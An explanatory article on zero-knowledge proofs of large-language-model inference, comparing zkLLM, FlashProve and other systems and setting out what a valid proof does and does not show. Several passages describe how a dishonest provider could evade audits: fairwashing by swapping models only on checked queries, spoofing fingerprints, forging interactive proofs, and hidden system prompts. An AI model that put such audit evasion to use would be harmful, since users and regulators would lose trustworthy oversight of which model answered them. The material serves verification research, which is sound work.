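ZKTorch (Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a general-purpose compiler that turns machine-learning models into zero-knowledge proofs. Karvonen and colleagues quote a ZKTorch proving time of about 2,646 seconds per token for LLaMa-2-7B. zkLLM took 620 seconds for a pass over 2,048 tokens on the same model. If the ZKTorch figure is actually the time for one pass, zkLLM was about four times as fast, though the hardware may have differed. ZKTorch's advantage is that developers can use it for many kinds of models without designing a protocol for each.

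Per-token figures are hard to compare across this field. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a commentary by the company noze on the numbers published by August 2026, mentions a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one CPU core but describes no experimental set-up. The commentary also covers the start-up Attestable, which announced early results on a single H100 GPU that month. Attestable's system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, eight times the length in zkLLM's main experiment, and also rounds the matrix products to integers.

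*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stays closer to zkLLM's design. According to its code documentation, the system combines sumcheck with the more efficient form of the logUp lookup argument, which zkLLM did not use. It proves inference for GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 2 from the first layer to the choice of the most likely next token. This fills the gap in zkLLM's specification, at least for models that always choose that token.

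The largest advance since zkLLM is FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents proofs of inference as a way to detect when a routing service has secretly substituted another model or an attacker has tampered with the output. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The table compares this with the earlier figures.

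| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2-13B | one A100, 40 GB | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 188 kB | measured |
| ZKTorch (2025) | LLaMa-2-7B | — | 2,646 s per token | — | as quoted by Karvonen and colleagues |
| FlashProve (2026), one request | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100, 80 GB | about 59 s for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB | calculated from measured speed |
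| FlashProve (2026), 24 requests together | Llama 4 Maverick | one H100, 80 GB | 221 to 226 s for 24,576 tokens | 18.78 MB per request | measured |

At full speed, FlashProve proves about 43 times as many tokens per second as zkLLM did on LLaMa-2-13B. Part of this speedup comes from the H100 being a newer and faster GPU than the A100. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

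Anthropic's team also measured FlashProve's overhead directly by comparing it with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, running Maverick on eight H100s. Pogorelec gives an overhead of about 72 times per GPU across the runs and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The nearest comparison for zkLLM is probably the estimate of 500 to 800 times, since vLLM's figures come from serving requests. This would make FlashProve's overhead 5 to 11 times lower, a much smaller improvement than the one in tokens per second.

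Part of the gain comes from the choice of model. Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters are active for each token, and the prover's work depends on the active ones. Llama 2 uses every weight for every token, so it has no inactive parameters to skip. Maverick needs only slightly more arithmetic per token than LLaMa-2-13B.

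FlashProve also gets much of its speed from proving many finished requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17.41 tokens per second for a single request and 111.23 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reached 123.31 but was unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB. A provider therefore has to choose between higher throughput and shorter waits. A single request takes about a minute, while a user whose request is in a batch of 24 waits nearly four.

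The prover avoids the memory problem by keeping the weights in main memory and sending them to the GPU roughly one layer at a time. It needs about 290 GB of main memory. The weights are also in a 4-bit format, a quarter of the size of 16-bit weights. The vLLM runs used an 8-bit format, so the overhead comparison is between different versions of the model.

FlashProve also uses different cryptography from zkLLM. A large enough quantum computer could break the binding guarantee of zkLLM's elliptic-curve commitments and let the prover swap the weights. FlashProve builds its proofs from hash functions, for which nobody knows a comparable attack. Hash-based proofs are usually large, because the verifier checks many randomly chosen entries of the prover's tables and needs a chain of hashes for each one. For a request of at most 1,024 tokens, or a few kilobytes of text, a FlashProve proof is about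 100 times the size of a zkLLM proof. Checking the FlashProve proof takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads or 21 seconds on one, compared with about 4 seconds for zkLLM.

Committing to Maverick takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. That is a long time for a single audit, and having to repeat it could constrain a popular service. The cap of 1,024 tokens is more restrictive because it rules out long documents and most extended conversations. zkLLM handled twice that length in 2024.

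FlashProve's team put more work into checking the system itself. They proved the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and also used Lean to write a slow reference verifier. The faster C++ verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof. Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped build the system, and that the team wanted machine-checked guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, and people still have to audit the prover by hand.

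## What does a valid proof show about a claim made for a model?

If a zkLLM proof passes, the verifier can be confident that the public architecture and the committed weights give the stated output for the given prompt, up to a stated numerical tolerance. The tolerance allows for rounding and for a deviation of about 1% in each row of attention weights. The output here is the model's scores for the next token, because zkLLM has no protocol for proving how a service chose its tokens from those scores. Claims about a model's identity, quality or safety need further evidence.

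### The formal guarantee

Sun and colleagues support the statement with results on completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge. An honest prover can fail because of a division by zero, but the probability is at most on the order of C/p, where C is the total size of the tensors in the non-arithmetic operations and p is the size of the field, about 2²⁵⁴. The attention heads of LLaMa-2-13B need about 47 billion lookups on a full sequence, so this probability is roughly 2⁻²¹⁸.

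The soundness theorem covers tlookup, and adding the error probabilities of the sumchecks and the commitment openings extends it to the whole forward pass. The commitment limits the overall security because it relies on the discrete logarithm problem, which is easier to attack than the random checks. Under the paper's assumptions, a field of this size gives at most about 127 bits of security, so an attack would take around 2¹²⁷ steps, far more than ordinary computers can perform.

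The zero-knowledge theorem, which Sun and colleagues adapt from zkCNN, involves a *simulator* that fakes a transcript without ever seeing the weights. The simulator makes up a commitment before an attacker chooses the prompt, then receives only the correct output and makes up a matching proof. No feasible attacker can tell the fake commitment and proof from real ones.

This theorem assumes that the prover uses zero-knowledge variants of sumcheck together with Pedersen commitments. Proofs with unmasked sumcheck would still pass verification, so developers have to check for themselves that the prover uses the masked version.

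### Four claims about a model

**"The same model answered both times."** If a provider answers one prompt in March and another in June, and both proofs pass against the same commitment and architecture, the same weights must have produced both outputs. Two customers who want to compare their results also need to know that they hold the same commitment, because a provider could give each of them a different one and every proof would still pass. Publishing a single commitment for everyone prevents this.

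A commitment includes a random number, so committing twice to the same weights gives two different values. A new commitment is therefore not evidence of a new model.

A valid proof can support the claim **"This is the model that was audited"** only if the auditor has tied the audit to the commitment. An auditor who has the weights and the random numbers used to make the commitment can recompute it and record it in the audit report. An auditor who can only send prompts can require a proof against the commitment for each test.

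*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another option, a trusted registrar, for a different kind of transformer. Before any customer sends a request, the publisher submits the architecture and weights to the registrar, which checks the declared structure, fixes the commitments and publishes an identifier for the model. Each later proof refers to this identifier and to a new value for each request, so the provider can't reuse an old proof. The protocol doesn't keep the model confidential. The paper also excludes correct registration from the protocol's guarantees. If the registrar publishes the wrong model's commitment under a name, proofs for that model will still pass.

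To fully establish that a model scored X on a benchmark, the prover needs a proof for every item. Proving 1,000 full-length sequences for LLaMa-2-13B, at 803 seconds each, would take about 9.3 days on one A100. Verification would take a little over an hour, and the proofs would total 188 MB. The parties also have to agree on the list of items and the marking rules beforehand, or the developer could leave out items that the model got wrong.

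Sampling can reduce the proving time. Suppose the developer publishes all 1,000 answers, and the verifier then picks 60 at random and asks for proofs. If 50 of the 1,000 answers are false, the verifier has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, and proving the sample takes about 13 hours. Catching smaller exaggerations takes larger samples. Even proofs of all 1,000 answers wouldn't show that the score reflects general ability, since the developer might have trained the model on the test questions.

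A valid zkLLM proof doesn't show that a model was trained lawfully or that it is safe. The proof starts from finished weights, and the verifier learns nothing about the data used to train them. Proofs of training exist for small models, but Sun and colleagues write that extending them to large language models "may pose insurmountable challenges". Even a complete proof of training wouldn't show whether the developer had the right to use the data.

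Safety depends on how a model behaves across a huge range of prompts, and each proof covers only one. A harmful reply can also have a valid proof, which a regulator could use to tie that reply to the committed model. Proofs for many harmless replies are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, since the next prompt could still produce something dangerous.

A proof can, however, show that an earlier certificate applies to the model in use. If an auditor has examined a model's training data and recorded the model's commitment, later proofs show that the outputs come from that model. The certificate's reliability still depends on the audit.

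### From the committed weights to the service

A commitment doesn't show whose weights it contains, so a developer could commit to a copy of somebody else's model and produce valid proofs for it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the guarantee applies only to the committed weights and doesn't tie them to any outside reference model. If the weights are open, anyone can compare the commitment with the published files, provided the prover reveals its random numbers. Secret weights have to be inspected by someone trustworthy.

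The fixed-point version may also choose different tokens from the floating-point model that providers normally serve. If a customer asks for a proof of a reply that the floating-point model wrote, an honest provider may find that the fixed-point version would have written something else. A dishonest provider could use this difference as an excuse. To avoid the problem, the provider would have to serve the fixed-point version or agree with the customer in advance on how much the two may differ.

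Even a floating-point model often gives different replies when run again on the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, run 1,000 times on one prompt with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different outputs. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling, and changing the order changes the rounding. Comparing a served reply with a proved one word by word would therefore produce many false alarms.

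The verifier also has to know the architecture and the complete input. Sun and colleagues assume that a technical report describes the architecture, but some leading developers keep it secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The input includes any *system prompt*, the instructions that a provider puts before the user's text. A few sentences in this prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. For example, Ong and colleagues tested system prompts that told a model to advertise a vitamin supplement or to avoid talking about homelessness. An audit without the system prompt could miss such behaviour, even with a valid proof for every reply.

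Finally, a provider can use a different model for queries that it doesn't have to prove. Anchuri and colleagues describe *fairwashing*, in which a provider serves users a biased model but switches to an unbiased one during an audit. With zkLLM, such a provider could commit to the unbiased model and give valid proofs for every audit query while still serving users the biased one.

### Why the proof convinces only its verifier

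zkLLM is interactive, and its soundness depends on the prover not knowing the verifier's random numbers in advance. In the earlier sumcheck example, the true sum was 11 and the honest prover's first message was the line 7X + 2. Suppose the prover wants to claim a sum of 12 and knows that the verifier will pick 1. It can send 6X + 3 instead. This passes the first check, because 3 + 9 = 12, and at X = 1 both lines give 9. From there on, the prover can answer honestly and the false claim passes.

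A verifier who chose the random numbers privately, after each of the prover's messages, knows that the prover didn't have them in advance. Someone who reads the transcript later can't know this, because the two parties could have agreed on the numbers beforehand. A zkLLM proof given to a regulator would therefore not by itself convince a court or the public.

The standard remedy is the *Fiat-Shamir heuristic*, in which the prover replaces each of the verifier's random numbers with a hash of the statement, the commitments and all the messages so far. Changing a message changes the next number unpredictably, so the prover can't prepare a false message for a number it already knows. Anyone can recompute the hashes later. Liang and colleagues stress that every number must depend on the entire preceding transcript. Adding public randomness doesn't remove this requirement. The security argument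 also models the hash function as perfectly random.

The public zkLLM code runs the prover's and verifier's work side by side for each component, and it saves to files some intermediate values that only the prover should see. A real verifier must not use those files as input. In the project's README, Sun and colleagues warn that the code has had no security audit and isn't ready for industrial use. They recommend separating the two parties and ideally applying Fiat-Shamir, which would require "a systematic re-design of the entire system".

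According to the README, the demonstration code also differs fundamentally from the version used for most of the timing measurements. The demonstration proves one layer at a time and leaves out the planned optimization of batching across layers. Running it therefore tests whether the components work, but may not reproduce the published timings.

Others would have to do the redesign. In *Message for the Web3/Blockchain Community Regarding zkLLM*, Sun declines to help with implementations. Other groups have designed systems to be non-interactive from the start, including Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025) in *zkGPT*.

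### Cheaper checks

Several methods take far less computation than a full proof, but they either require the verifier to have the weights or give a weaker guarantee. The table compares some of them with zkLLM. The time in the zkLLM row was measured by Anchuri and colleagues, who ran the public code for Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. They used the same GPU for their own trace-sampling method.

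| Method | What the verifier needs | Provider's extra cost | Verifier's cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | commitment | 388 s | 2.36 s |
| TOPLOC | all the weights | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, little computation | one pass over the text |
| Token-DiFR | all the weights and the random seed | none | one pass over the text |
| Trace sampling | commitment | about 6 ms | 12 ms, for a 3.4 MB proof |

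TOPLOC records a fingerprint of the model's internal values. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and encodes them compactly. The verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares its own values, allowing for rounding differences. Checking the text this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it. In tests with 2,000 prompts, Ong and colleagues accepted every reply from the right model and rejected every reply from a different one. They also caught all the altered system prompts, but found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

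A fingerprint can't show which model wrote the text. A provider could write a reply with a cheap model, run the expensive model over it once, and submit the expensive model's fingerprint. The verifier would see a perfect match, and the provider would save much of the cost of generation. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

DiFR addresses this by checking which tokens the provider chose. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they pick the same token more than 98% of the time. When they differ, the verifier measures how strongly its own model preferred its token to the provider's. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and for one model they were sometimes hard to tell from normal differences between GPUs.

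Both methods work well for open models, where anyone can get the weights. For a secret model, the verifier would have to be the developer or someone the developer trusts with the weights. A regulator with that access could run DiFR with a tiny fraction of the computation zkLLM needs, which would make the argument for a zero-knowledge proof much weaker.

In trace sampling, the verifier doesn't need to hold all the weights. The prover commits to the value of every neuron during the forward pass. The verifier then follows a random path from the output back to the input, and at each step checks one neuron's value against the weights and values that feed into it. The speed comparison with zkLLM may be unfair, because Anchuri and colleagues don't give the sequence length for their zkLLM run. The committed tensors in trace sampling had 64 rows, which suggests a sequence of 64 tokens.

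The guarantee is also much weaker, because it applies only when a provider runs a substantially different model and submits that model's true values. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge values for Llama-2-7B, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to passing, but they have no proof that better forgeries would fail. If a cheater can confine its changes to a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, one random path has only about a 0.02% chance of including that neuron. The method also reveals the weights and values along each path, so a developer who answered many checks would gradually reveal the model. Proving the path check in zero knowledge would avoid this and should still take less computation than proving the whole forward pass.

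*Watermarks* are signals that a developer hides in a model's output so that a detector can recognise it later. They help identify AI-generated text, but they don't show that a particular set of weights computed a reply correctly. Ong and colleagues add that watermarks and similar markers can make a model worse, and that a provider may recognise the test queries and cheat on other queries.

With *hardware attestation*, a processor runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement about the software it loaded, which can include a hash of the weights. The model runs in ordinary arithmetic and there is no proof to compute, so the overhead is usually small. The weights can also stay secret. But the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering, and security researchers have extracted signing keys from earlier processors. Tampering is a serious concern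 when the provider is under suspicion, because the provider often has physical possession of the machine. Like a commitment, attestation also does not establish whose weights the processor loaded.

### Occasional proofs or a proof for every query

Occasional proofs can be enough to catch a provider that cheats often. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of its replies, 300 randomly chosen checks have about a 95% chance of catching it. At 803 seconds per proof, those checks take less than three days on one A100. Anchuri and colleagues argue that heavy penalties would deter a rational provider even if each check had a low chance of detecting cheating. Karvonen and colleagues argue that faulty software tends to affect many replies, so it shows up in a small sample.

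Checking a sample of queries works only if the provider can't tell which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, the provider could fairwash by running the claimed model only on those queries. The verifier should therefore choose from replies the provider has already sent, and the provider has to keep enough of a record to prove them later. With zkLLM, the provider also has to serve the fixed-point version of the model, because the proof has to match the reply the user received.

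Proving every query is easiest to justify when a single reply matters. A provider that tampers with one reply in a million has a 0.03% chance of being caught by 300 random checks. The provider might tamper only with replies to one customer, or to a few medical or legal questions where a changed answer does great harm. Random audits would give those users almost no protection, so they would need a proof of their own reply before acting on it.

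For many uses, giving users the right to demand a proof of any reply afterwards would be a reasonable compromise. The provider would have to produce only the proofs that users request, but would need to be able to prove any reply. This wouldn't help someone who has to act on a reply at once, and with an interactive proof system the user would have to take part in the proof or trust somebody who did.
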